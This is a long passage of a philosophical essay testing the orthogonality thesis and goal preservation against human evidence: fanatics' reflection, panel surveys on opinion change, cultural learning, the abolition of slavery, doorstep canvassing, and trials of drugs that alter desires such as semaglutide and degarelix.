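One study gives Railton some support, though. He writes that infants begin to distinguish deliberate from accidental harm by the end of their first year. In 2017 Sandra Baez and colleagues tested 66 imprisoned members of Colombian paramilitary groups on stories in which someone tried to harm another person and failed, or caused harm by mistake. The prisoners judged the characters mainly by the outcomes, while a comparison group judged them mainly by their intentions. Living through years of killing might have dulled the prisoners' judgement, so this difference need not be what led them into violence.

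Dung replies to Railton by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. An agent may know exactly what morality requires and not care, like the cube-making machine that could get top marks in an ethics exam. Dung also notes that Railton claims only that general and moral learning seem to be entangled, which would make a moral superintelligence more likely but not certain.

Dung offers psychopaths as possible human examples of people who understand morality and are unmoved by it. Moral internalists would say that a killer who calls killing wrong does not really mean it, but Dung finds little comfort in this, since the killer would go on killing. Adolf Eichmann told his judges in 1961 that he had tried to live by Kant's moral philosophy, and he gave a roughly correct statement of its main principle. However well he understood it, it had not kept him from organising the deportation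 of Jews to the death camps.

Dung is right that an agent could understand morality and not care about it, but Railton's evidence concerns whether people who understand morality also tend to care about it. Children apparently do, and the small correlations with altruism suggest the same of adults.

### Have fanatics thought about their goals?

Müller and Cannon could answer that all the gifted villains were able to reflect on their goals but did not. This is probably true of some. A recruit whom al-Qaeda chose for being inquisitive and unchallenging would be good at finding means but uninterested in judging ends, a human example of instrumental intelligence. According to the sociologist Nilüfer Göle, engineers in Turkey's peaceful Islamist parties claimed to know the "one best way" to solve social problems, which suggests that they treated society's goals as settled.

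Other fanatics thought a great deal. Kaczynski argued for the end of technological civilisation in a 35,000-word essay, and persuaded two newspapers to publish it by promising to stop his bombings. He justified the murders briefly, saying that he had needed them to get attention. Otto Ohlendorf, an economist whose squad killed about 90,000 people, explained calmly at his trial that it had shot children because they would grow up to be as dangerous as their parents. He could follow an objection and reply to it, but he did not ask whether the security of Germans was worth the killing. Both men reflected on some parts of their plans but not others.

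However, it would be unfair to assume that anyone who kept an evil goal cannot have reflected properly, because that would make the claim impossible to refute, much as Häggström's definition of a final goal made it impossible for anyone to revise one. A fairer test is to look at what happens when people do examine such a cause. Hans Scholl was an enthusiastic Hitler Youth leader who turned against the Nazis, and the regime executed him in 1943 for writing and distributing leaflets against it. He and several of his friends in the resistance were medical students at Munich. Thousands of other students had the same education and read some of the same books, but most of them stayed loyal or kept quiet. Reflection can free a fanatic, but education does not guarantee that it will. The experiments on partisan reasoning also suggest that greater ability does little to make people fairer to the other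 side.

Another difficulty is that a fanatic's cause may not be his final goal. Some Islamist militants may want to reach Paradise and see violence as the way there. If so, they share their final goal with millions of peaceful believers and differ in what they believe God requires. A reviewer for Reading Religion complained that *Engineers of Jihad* avoided the relationship between jihad and Islam. Identifying militants' final goals requires considering that relationship. If a militant would abandon an attack because a scholar he trusted convinced him that God forbade it, he wants salvation more than he wants the attack.

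Others may ultimately want status or belonging. The Saudi figures suggest that some engineers who became militants elsewhere would have stayed at home if they had found the careers they expected. The terrorism researcher Bruce Hoffman has retold a Palestinian general's story about Black September, the group that killed 11 members of the Israeli Olympic team in Munich in 1972. Its leaders wanted to disband it, so they introduced about a hundred of its fighters to women and offered money and a flat to each man who married, with more money if the couple had a baby. According to the general, the men settled down, and later refused even to travel abroad on legitimate business because they feared arrest. Nobody has confirmed the story, but it suggests that many of these men had wanted comradeship or a purpose, and that a family gave them enough of both.

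Kaczynski's private papers support the same conclusion. In 1971, seven years before his first bomb, he wrote in his journal that his motive would be personal revenge and that he did not expect to achieve anything by it. He added that the publicity might help to interest people in the problem of technology. By 1995 he was publicly giving that problem as his reason. He may have come to care about it for its own sake, or he may only have used it to make his anger seem respectable.

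This uncertainty weakens both the argument from the list of villains and one of Dung's replies. When critics object that people often change their final goals, Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. But if all human beings have the same few final goals, then Hitler, Wiles and the Buddhist differ only in how they pursue them, and the commenter's list no longer shows that intelligence can serve almost any final goal. Anyone who uses the list to show this has to accept that people can acquire final goals that evolution did not give them, such as proving Fermat's last theorem or destroying a people. Müller and Cannon would readily accept this, and would ask why a mind that can acquire such a goal could not also give one up by thinking about it.

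## Do people's values change through reflection or through culture?

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, dropped the question. Many supporters of the law may have died still supporting it, while younger people may have picked up the opposite view from friends and teachers without much thought. The decline therefore does not show that millions of people thought the matter over and gave up a prejudice.

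The difference matters because Müller and Cannon cite people as minds that examine and revise their goals. If most people absorb their values from those around them and then keep them, the human record is mainly evidence of how values spread through a group, and weaker evidence of what one reasoning mind would do alone.

### Asking the same people three times

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two models of how people's opinions form and change. In the settled dispositions model, people form their opinions when they are young, and later events change them only temporarily. A society's opinions then change mainly because old people die and younger people with different opinions take their place, which sociologists call cohort replacement. In the active updating model, adults keep changing their opinions, and each change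 lasts until something else changes it. Updating need not involve reflection, since it also covers a man who adopts his new wife's politics and keeps them.

Let $y_{it}$ be person $i$'s answer to a question in interview $t$, and let $v_{it}$ stand for whatever happens to influence her at the time. The two models are

$$\text{settled: } y_{it} = U_i + v_{it} \qquad\qquad \text{updating: } y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

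where $U_i$ is her fixed tendency to answer in a certain way.

Two interviews cannot tell these models apart. Suppose Carol rates her support for government help to the poor as 2 out of 5 in one interview and 4 in the next. She may have changed her mind, or she may be a lifelong 3 who felt stingy the first time and generous the second. If she has updated, the best guess for a third interview is 4, her latest answer. If she is settled, the best guess is 3, the average of the two. Her own third answer would prove little, but with many respondents Kiley and Vaisey could estimate how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

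$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \varphi\beta y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\beta y_{i1}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 means that the two are equally useful, as the settled model predicts, and a $\varphi$ near 1 means that only the second matters.

One of Kiley and Vaisey's real examples is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of a lasting change.

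That estimate is probably too low by half. If $x$ people changed permanently and the others were equally likely to give either answer the third time, then $x + (257 - x)/2 = 147$, so $x = 37$, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

### How often adults change their minds

Kiley and Vaisey applied the method to 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions and little on most of the rest. By their way of counting, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most individual questions, and on every question the figure was 5% or less. These figures would still be small if doubled, as in the abortion example.

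Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the answers with a different statistical method. They treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

Lasting changes were somewhat more common among young adults. They were also more common in things that other people can see or help maintain, such as going to church or belonging to a political party. A woman who starts attending church makes friends there who expect her to keep coming, but nobody notices if she returns to her old opinion of the banks.

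Gay rights were the main exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed updating, while Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed gay marriage and some Republicans began to support it. Support for legalising marijuana also grew in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to cohort replacement. People can evidently revise a moral opinion in middle age during a national debate about it, but many may have followed their party's leaders rather than reasoned their way to the new opinion.

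The method has weaknesses that favour the settled model. A careless answer looks the same as a passing change of mind. If everyone had become more tolerant by the same amount, the shift would have changed only the constant $\alpha$, and the method would not have detected it. Four years is also a short time in an adult life.

Surveys that question different people each time cover longer periods and support the same conclusion. The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation* reports that in 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, including 55% of those born before 1928 but only 25% of those aged 26 or under. Nearly half a century later, about a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, although each generation's opinion had hardly changed. In 2016 Vaisey and Omar Lizardo looked for this pattern across many American attitudes. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change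 more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) describes their study as, in effect, a test of whether the current year or a person's date of birth better predicts their opinions. Vaisey and Lizardo found that most beliefs stayed fairly stable within each generation.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020 and found that the replacement of older generations by younger ones explained more of the change on topics that people find hard to discuss. They suggest that beliefs on these topics may be central to how people see the world, and that people seldom hear anything that would make them reconsider.

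Studies that follow the same people for longer do find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years. Of 428 questions, 297 best fitted a model in which each person drifts gradually in some direction. The drift was slow, though. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) estimates it at an average of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 53% of it.

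Edelmann and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask how much adults change than whether they change. They divided the lasting variation in answers to 609 questions from five countries into differences that existed before the study and changes that people made during it. The changes accounted for about 9% of this variation on a typical question and 26% at most. On more than 80% of the American questions, change accounted for a smaller share among college graduates than among other people. We would expect the opposite if education made people readier to revise their views throughout life. But graduates may have revised their views at college, before the interviews began.

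People may also lack occasions to reconsider their opinions. Keskintürk, Kiley and Vaisey (2025), in *What Are You Talking about*, asked 2,117 Americans about the issues behind 88 of the survey's questions. Most people had discussed most of the issues no more than twice in the past year. The issues people discussed more were generally also the ones they thought about more. So stable answers may reflect how seldom people examine their opinions, and do not necessarily mean that people would keep those opinions after examining them seriously.

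Averages can also hide a few dramatic changes. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual*, belief change, write the average change in a group as

$$\bar{\delta} = R \times S \times D$$

where $R$ is the share of people who changed, $S$ is how far they moved, and $D$ is the share of them who moved up minus the share who moved down. Imagine 100 people whose average support for a policy rises by half a point on a ten-point scale. Perhaps all of them moved up half a point, or ten of them moved up five points and the others stayed put. Or perhaps 30 moved up and ten moved down by 2.5 points each. Keskintürk and colleagues used simulations to look for the combinations that could have produced the rise in support for legal marijuana, and very different ones fitted the same answers. Müller and Cannon would find ten real conversions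 much more interesting than a hundred slight drifts, but the surveys can rarely identify who was converted.

None of these studies measured final goals directly. A woman may hold the same opinion of abortion for 40 years and in that time stop caring about money, status or God. Still, opinions are easier to change than a way of life, so their stability makes it less likely that most adults regularly revise their final goals.

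### Copying without knowing why

If people settle many of their values when young, they may learn them from others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their achievements less to individual cleverness than to their skill at learning from one another, often without understanding what they learn.

One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon grate and wash it, separate the starch, fibre and liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. A clever woman who only boiled the root would save hours of work, and her family would seem well. But the remaining cyanide could damage their health over several years, and she would be unlikely to trace the illness to the change. She would be better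 off following her mother's method without knowing the reason for it. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa in the 16th century without the Amazonian methods, and it still poisons people there.

Learners cannot test every practice, so they have to choose whom to imitate. Henrich thinks they favour people who are skilled, successful or similar to themselves, and people others already defer to. Since a learner cannot tell which of a great hunter's habits make him successful, she may also copy his prayers and his opinion of the neighbouring tribe. Values can spread this way through a whole population of intelligent people without any of them considering whether those values are worth having.

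Copying earlier generations works less well for values than for recipes. Badly prepared cassava makes people ill, and groups that keep making this mistake suffer over many generations. A cruel value may do no harm to those who hold it, and may even help them prosper at other people's expense. Long trial and error therefore gives people good reason to trust inherited cooking methods, but much less reason to trust inherited views on whom it is acceptable to enslave.

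### When a score becomes the goal

People also adopt goals from institutions and devices. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, hoping to visit museums, see operas and have long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it would not give them enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen doubts that they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than operas or dinners.

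Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version takes over. The simple version can be a grade average, a citation count, a school ranking or likes on social media. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) mentions people who join a social network to keep in touch with others and end up obsessed with their numbers there.

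Nguyen thinks numbers have this power because their clarity gives them an advantage both in private thought and when people have to justify themselves to others. A professor can more easily defend hiring the candidate with the most citations than the one whose work she found deepest. This fits Mercier and Sperber's prediction that people prefer choices they can easily defend.

The walkers probably first wanted steps for the sake of their health. If they would skip an opera for steps that do nothing more for their health, the count has become something like a final goal, much as money did for the miser. The change happened without reflection and apparently against their earlier values, so it supports the view that intelligence can serve almost any goal. But Nguyen objects to value capture because it replaces the adjustments people otherwise keep making to their values in light of their own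 experience. When we let an institution make these adjustments for us, he says, we "buy our values off the rack". On his account, reflecting on values is a normal part of life, but people easily hand it over to someone else.

### How opposition to slavery spread

The abolition of slavery is probably the best-known change in moral values, and it involved both solitary reflection and the other influences described so far. Some of the earliest white objectors in North America were Quakers, a Protestant movement that included many slaveholders. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local Quaker meeting a protest asking whether its members would like to be treated as slaves. The meeting found the matter too weighty and passed it to a higher one, and the highest meeting declined to judge it. In 1738 Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, ran a sword through a hollowed-out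 book at a Quaker gathering, splashing the people around him with red juice from a bladder inside. His fellow Quakers disowned him.

When John Woolman was a young shop assistant in New Jersey, his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but told both buyer and seller that he thought slaveholding was inconsistent with Christianity. He later refused such work and spent decades visiting Quaker slaveholders to reason with them. In 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers resolved to expel members who would not free their slaves, 88 years after the Germantown protest.

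These men reasoned against nearly everyone around them, and Müller and Cannon's argument depends on that kind of independence. But the men began from a rule their opponents also professed, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Bernard Williams would say that they reasoned from something they already cared about. Enslaved people did not need to revise their values to oppose slavery, and they had resisted it from the start.

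In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge student, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the honour of winning, but what he read horrified him. On the road to London after collecting the prize, he concluded that if his essay was true, somebody ought to end the slave trade. In 1787 he helped found a committee of 12 men, nine of them Quakers, to campaign against it. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions to Parliament, which banned the British slave trade in 1807. Most of those who signed had heard a sermon, read a pamphlet or been brought the petition by a neighbour, whereas Clarkson had spent months on the evidence.

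John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", examined his soul constantly, but this did not make him question the slave trade while the people around him accepted it. He commanded slave ships for several years after his religious awakening, and gave up the sea in 1754 because of illness. He later admitted that he had no moral doubts about the trade at the time. He published his condemnation of it in 1788, once the campaign for abolition was under way.

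### Was abolition likely to happen anyway?

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown tries to explain why the British movement against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier. His broad answer is the American Revolution and its aftermath. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades but had not acted. During the war, each side mocked the other for talking of liberty while profiting from slaves, and opposing the trade became a way to show one's own virtue and one's country's. On this account, the arguments came first, and a political crisis gave people a reason to act on them.

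Historians have long debated whether slavery would have ended without the campaigners. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies declined in economic importance, though later historians have replied that the slave trade was thriving when Parliament abolished it. The philosopher William MacAskill stresses the campaigners and rebels in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In an interview quoted in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he says that abolition, "at least arguably", "was significantly contingent", meaning that it could easily have gone otherwise. According to HistPhil (2023), a blog on the history of philanthropy, MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, and almost all recent scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

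Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill gives moral change too much credit for ending slavery and neglects revolution, war and payments to slaveholders. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by force, the American South gave up slavery after losing a civil war, and in 1833 Parliament agreed to pay British owners £20 million. Many slaveholders never changed their values, but other people took away their power to act on them.

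Aristotle knew of people who called slavery unnatural and unjust, and he set out to answer them. For some two thousand years after that, many intelligent people knew the objection and lived with slavery. This long delay makes it harder to believe that thoughtful people would eventually have turned against slavery in almost any history. MacAskill's view fits the orthogonality thesis rather well, because it implies that a clever and reflective civilisation could have kept its slaves. Müller and Cannon could reply that most of those people never seriously considered the objection, and that many who did had money at stake.

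### Honour and old arguments

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes the same delay in the end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and slavery in the British Empire. He argues that people knew the moral arguments against each practice long before they abandoned it, and gave it up when its connection with honour, which he understands as a right to respect, changed. Chinese critics had deplored the crushing of girls' feet for centuries, but footbinding collapsed within about a generation once reformers such as Kang Youwei warned that it made China an object of ridicule abroad. In Britain, Appiah argues, working people came to see slavery as an insult to the manual labour they lived by.

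The wish for respect may therefore have brought about changes that argument alone could not. But honour had also kept men duelling, and in some places it still leads families to murder their daughters, so it does not by itself favour good causes. Somebody has to persuade people that a practice is shameful, and the old arguments become useful for that.

The end of footbinding, a custom that had lasted for centuries, may also have left most parents' final goals unchanged. A father who had his daughter's feet bound usually wanted her to marry well. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, a father could arrange a good marriage for his daughter without hurting her.

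### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Researchers have also tested whether campaigners can prompt reflection directly. In 2014 the journal Science published a study suggesting that a short conversation could lastingly change opinions on gay marriage. Science retracted it the next year, after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to repeat it and found irregularities. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) describes the experiment the two then published, which supported much the same conclusion.

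Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied canvassing by volunteers and staff of gay and transgender rights groups in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. According to PBS's *face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, who were randomly assigned to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers encouraged voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. The aim was to prompt what psychologists call active processing, in which people put effort into thinking a message through. Prejudice fell markedly among these voters, and the change lasted at least three months. Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face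 talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes* reports that the change was larger than the one in American attitudes to gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012.

This is good evidence that adults can revise a moral attitude when someone gets them to think about it, including adults the survey researchers would class as settled. The voters seem to have applied a value they already had, a dislike of unfair judgement, to people they had not thought about in that way.

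Larger trials that Kalla and Broockman published in 2020 found smaller effects and tested what causes them. Canvassers who only offered arguments about immigration did not change voters' attitudes, but those who also swapped personal stories with voters and listened without judging improved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That is close to the 0.07 by which Lersch's respondents typically drifted in ten years, although the two figures concern different attitudes. In Kalla and Broockman's later experiments, hearing about the experience of someone from the other group worked more consistently than being asked to imagine oneself in that person's place, which is closer to solitary reflection.

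## What do people choose when they can alter their own desires?

Unlike the voters in Miami, who did not know that a doorstep conversation would change their attitude, someone who takes a drug to weaken a craving knows what she is about to change and can refuse. Her choice tests how far people resemble the paperclip maker. An agent that preserves its final goals should refuse anything that would alter them and accept anything that only removes an obstacle to achieving them.

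### A pill that would make Gandhi want to kill

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of such a refusal is Mohandas Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered, being offered a pill that would make him want to kill. According to the LessWrong page *preference stability*, Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would act on that desire, which he regards as bad. He would be glad afterward to have taken the pill, but he chooses according to the desires he has now.

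erratio, a LessWrong user, asked whether anything could change Gandhi's mind, for example if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. The answer depends on exactly what he wants. If he wants as few people as possible to die, he might take the pill, for much the same reason as the kidnapped paperclip maker changed its goal. If he wants never to kill anyone himself, he will still refuse.

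The writer Scott Alexander described how a series of smaller offers could overcome Gandhi's refusal. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. He then receives the same offer again and judges it with slightly weaker scruples. If he keeps accepting, he becomes the murderer he refused to become at the start. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit beforehand and arrange to lose some of his property if he goes past it. People's values often change in small steps, and someone who considers only the next step may not notice what she is losing.

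Real people also have many competing goals. Suppose a woman judges her life by $F + 2H$, where $F$ is her enjoyment of food and $H$ is her health. At present $F$ is 10 and $H$ is 3, for a total of 16. A drug that dulls her appetite would reduce $F$ to 4 and raise $H$ to 8, for a total of 20. She should take it, even if she enjoys food for its own sake, because it serves her present goals better overall. Goal preservation therefore allows a person to weaken one desire for the sake of the others.

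Someone who takes an appetite suppressant to eat less would already be eating less without it if she always did what she judged best. An AI whose only goal was making paperclips would seldom need such help. Someone who could keep to a diet might still want the drug because hunger is unpleasant, but much of the demand probably comes from people whose appetite leads them to eat more than they think they should.

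### What patients say about losing an appetite

Semaglutide is a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals. GLP-1 also acts on parts of the brain involved in reward. In *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, patients rated their craving for sweet food at 5.2 before treatment and 3.3 three months later. Their rating of how hard it was to resist hunger between meals fell from 5.9 to 3.1. The study had no comparison group, but the change is large.

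Patients taking obesity drugs often describe their reduced desire for food as a gain in control. One forum user quoted in *A Qualitative Analysis of Patient Experiences Using Semaglutide 2.4 mg* wrote that the medicine had "given me back the control I needed". Patients interviewed for *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* found it liberating to stop thinking about food all the time, though for some the thoughts gradually returned. People who post on a forum about a drug may be unusually pleased with it, but their words are consistent with having lost an obstacle rather than something they valued.

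Many people nevertheless stop taking GLP-1 drugs. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues studied the records of about 125,000 American patients and reported in 2025 that 65% of those without diabetes had stopped within a year. Such records rarely show whether a patient missed her appetite, felt sick or could no longer afford the drug. Appetite usually returns when people stop. In a trial by John Wilding and colleagues, participants spent the year after treatment regaining about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

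### Drinking less without deciding to

Some patients who took drugs like semaglutide for their weight or diabetes found that they had also lost interest in alcohol, a change they had not asked for. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this effect in 48 people with a drinking problem who were not trying to cut down. For nine weeks, half received low weekly doses of semaglutide and the others received a placebo.

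Craving fell more in the semaglutide group. Its members drank on about as many days as the others, but drank less on those days. In a laboratory session, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink and paid them to put it off for up to 50 minutes. Semaglutide made no difference to how long they waited. Among the 25 with complete data on their drinking before and after treatment, those on semaglutide drank less once they started drinking. The drug seems to have changed how much alcohol people wanted more than whether they wanted any.

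Trials have also included people who do want to drink less. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and were seeking treatment for drinking. Everyone could have up to ten therapy sessions. Before treatment, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. After 26 weeks, this fell to about five days with semaglutide and nine with the placebo. Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with the placebo.

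Many participants could probably guess what they were taking, since 57% of the semaglutide group felt sick at some point, compared with 7% of the placebo group. But blood tests for alcohol confirmed the reduction in drinking. The semaglutide group reported somewhat better psychological health, but no better quality of life overall. Five people left the placebo group because they had got a semaglutide prescription elsewhere, although they may have wanted it mainly to lose weight.

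In a third trial, semaglutide tablets reduced heavy drinking and everyday craving, but not the trial's main measure, craving provoked in the laboratory (Singh and Das, 2026, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*). No randomised trial has yet established that people continue to drink less after they stop taking the drug.

Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, which makes alcohol less rewarding and prevents a high from heroin. Klausen and colleagues cite an analysis in which monthly injections gave drinkers about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than a placebo. A heroin user on daily tablets has to choose the treatment again every morning. They may feel differently by the end of the week, and can get the high back by skipping a few doses. Silvia Minozzi and colleagues reviewed trials of the tablets in 2011 and found that fewer than a third of participants stayed in treatment.

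Most people with a drinking problem never take a drug for it. Hendershot and colleagues estimate that less than 2% do in the United States. Many have never heard of the drugs or are ashamed to ask for them, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that people want to keep their desire to drink.

### Men who wanted to lose an attraction

Few people have stronger reasons to want a desire gone than men who are sexually attracted to children and do not want to harm them. Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020, *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*) recruited 52 such men, all diagnosed with pedophilic disorder, through a Swedish telephone helpline. Half received a placebo and half received one dose of degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that cuts testosterone to castration levels within three days.

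The researchers scored each man's risk of committing abuse from 0 to 15, using his sexual thoughts, self-control, empathy and his own estimate of what he might do. After two weeks the average fell from 7.4 to 4.4 with degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo. Nearly all the difference came from sexual interest and preoccupation, and the drug did not measurably improve self-control or empathy. After ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men given degarelix said they felt no attraction to minors, compared with 3 of the 26 given the placebo.

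These are mostly self-reports, and the trial did not measure whether the men committed abuse. Most of the men could probably guess which injection they had received, because 22 of the 25 on degarelix had reactions at the injection site, compared with one on the placebo. The researchers gave the men temporary identification numbers so they could speak more freely, but also had to warn them that the researchers would report suspected abuse.

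The injection, degarelix, could not remove only the desire the men wanted to lose. Forty-one of the 52 were not attracted exclusively to young children, so for most of them it probably also weakened desires they had no reason to regret. Of those given degarelix, 20 described good effects on their sexuality and 11 described bad ones. Two went into hospital with increased suicidal thoughts, and one of them had reported such thoughts before treatment. When the researchers offered another injection to extend the effects by ten weeks, 15 wanted it and nine did not. Of those who gave reasons for stopping, two mentioned their sexuality, two mentioned physical effects and two said the treatment had already done what they wanted.

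These men were like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, with a second-order desire to be rid of their attraction to children. Most of those who experienced the change still wanted it, as goal preservation predicts if they cared more about not harming children than about sex. Men who approve of their attraction do not call a helpline, and the trial gives no evidence that they would accept the drug.

### Traits that people would rather keep

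Healthy people might be more protective of their characters. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their minds. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Their moral views of an enhancement predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

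Unlike Gandhi, the participants seem to have been protecting their picture of themselves rather than a final goal. Ease in company isn't a final goal for most people, and being more relaxed at parties need not change what anyone wants from life. *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (DeGrazia, 2005) considers the claim that changing oneself with biotechnology is wrong because it threatens identity. A shy woman who became outgoing would still be the same person, in the sense that a baby and the adult it grows into are the same person. The story she tells about who she is might change, but many people change that story deliberately.

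The reluctance also depended on how the drug was described. When an advertisement presented it as enabling the person's real self rather than enhancing it, interest in changing a fundamental trait rose, and the preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. Gandhi's refusal to take the murder pill, by contrast, would not depend on how the pill was advertised. People who have used such drugs sometimes describe them in similar terms to the advertisement. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who felt more confident and sociable on the antidepressant. After she stopped taking it, she told him that she was not herself.

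In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check whether someone is merely attached to the way things are. They would ask a person who thinks a better memory would be bad whether a worse one would be good. If she rejects both, she needs to explain why her current memory is exactly right. The test works well for abilities, but less well for values. A woman who refuses both a pill that would make her care more about strangers and one that would make her care less may be preserving her goals consistently, since either pill would lead her to act in ways she now thinks mistaken.

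### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being in love, while they floated in a tank, unaware that the experiences were unreal. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that this showed they want more than pleasant feelings. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would similarly refuse, because imaginary paperclips would not increase the number of real ones.

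The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2010 survey in which the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already living in a machine, and to choose whether to leave. Just over half chose to leave when he said nothing about their real lives, but only 13% did when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

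| The choice | Chose reality or refused the pill |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Enter the machine, shorter version (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
| Take a pill with a similar effect on one's feelings (Hindriks and Douven) | 47% |
| Choose for a stranger who has spent half her life in the machine (Weijers) | 45% |
| Leave the machine for an unspecified real life (De Brigard) | 54% |
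| Leave the machine for a prison cell (De Brigard) | 13% |

If people simply valued reality above pleasure, they would leave the machine as readily as they refuse to enter it. The gap between 84% and 54% suggests that part of the refusal is attachment to the life they already have, though De Brigard's groups were small, about 24 students each. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) also mentions aversion to risk. Weijers judged that about a third of those who rejected the machine had ignored some part of Nozick's story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

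The students in the reversed story might still have been protecting their goals. A woman who learns that her husband and children exist only in a machine may want to stay in it because she loves them, even if she cares little for pleasure. The pill leaves people in contact with the world, so we can't learn from its results whether they value reality.

Some people refused to enter the experience machine because they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers who study well-being treat such answers as distortions, since Nozick told readers to assume that nobody would need their help. But these answers are among the most useful in the surveys for finding out what people want for its own sake. A father who won't plug in because his son needs him wants the boy to be looked after, and would not be satisfied with the experience of looking after him.

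### Drugs for love

Love for a particular person is one of the clearest examples of a final goal. A contented husband would refuse a pill that made him love someone more compatible instead, even if he believed it would make him happier. In *Love Drugs* (2020), Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu consider people who might have good reason to change their feelings. They propose research on whether drugs such as MDMA, together with counselling, could help couples whose affection has faded. They also discuss drugs that might weaken love, such as a woman's love for a man who beats her.

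In 2013, Earp, Savulescu and colleagues suggested that a drug against love might be justified if the love is clearly harmful, the person wants the drug and consents to it, the drug would help her follow her higher goals, and she might be unable to overcome the feeling without it. Under these conditions, the case resembles the degarelix trial, since the woman would be removing a desire she already disapproved of. But she may also love the man for his own sake, and then part of her would be in Gandhi's position, knowing that after taking the drug she would no longer care what happened to him.

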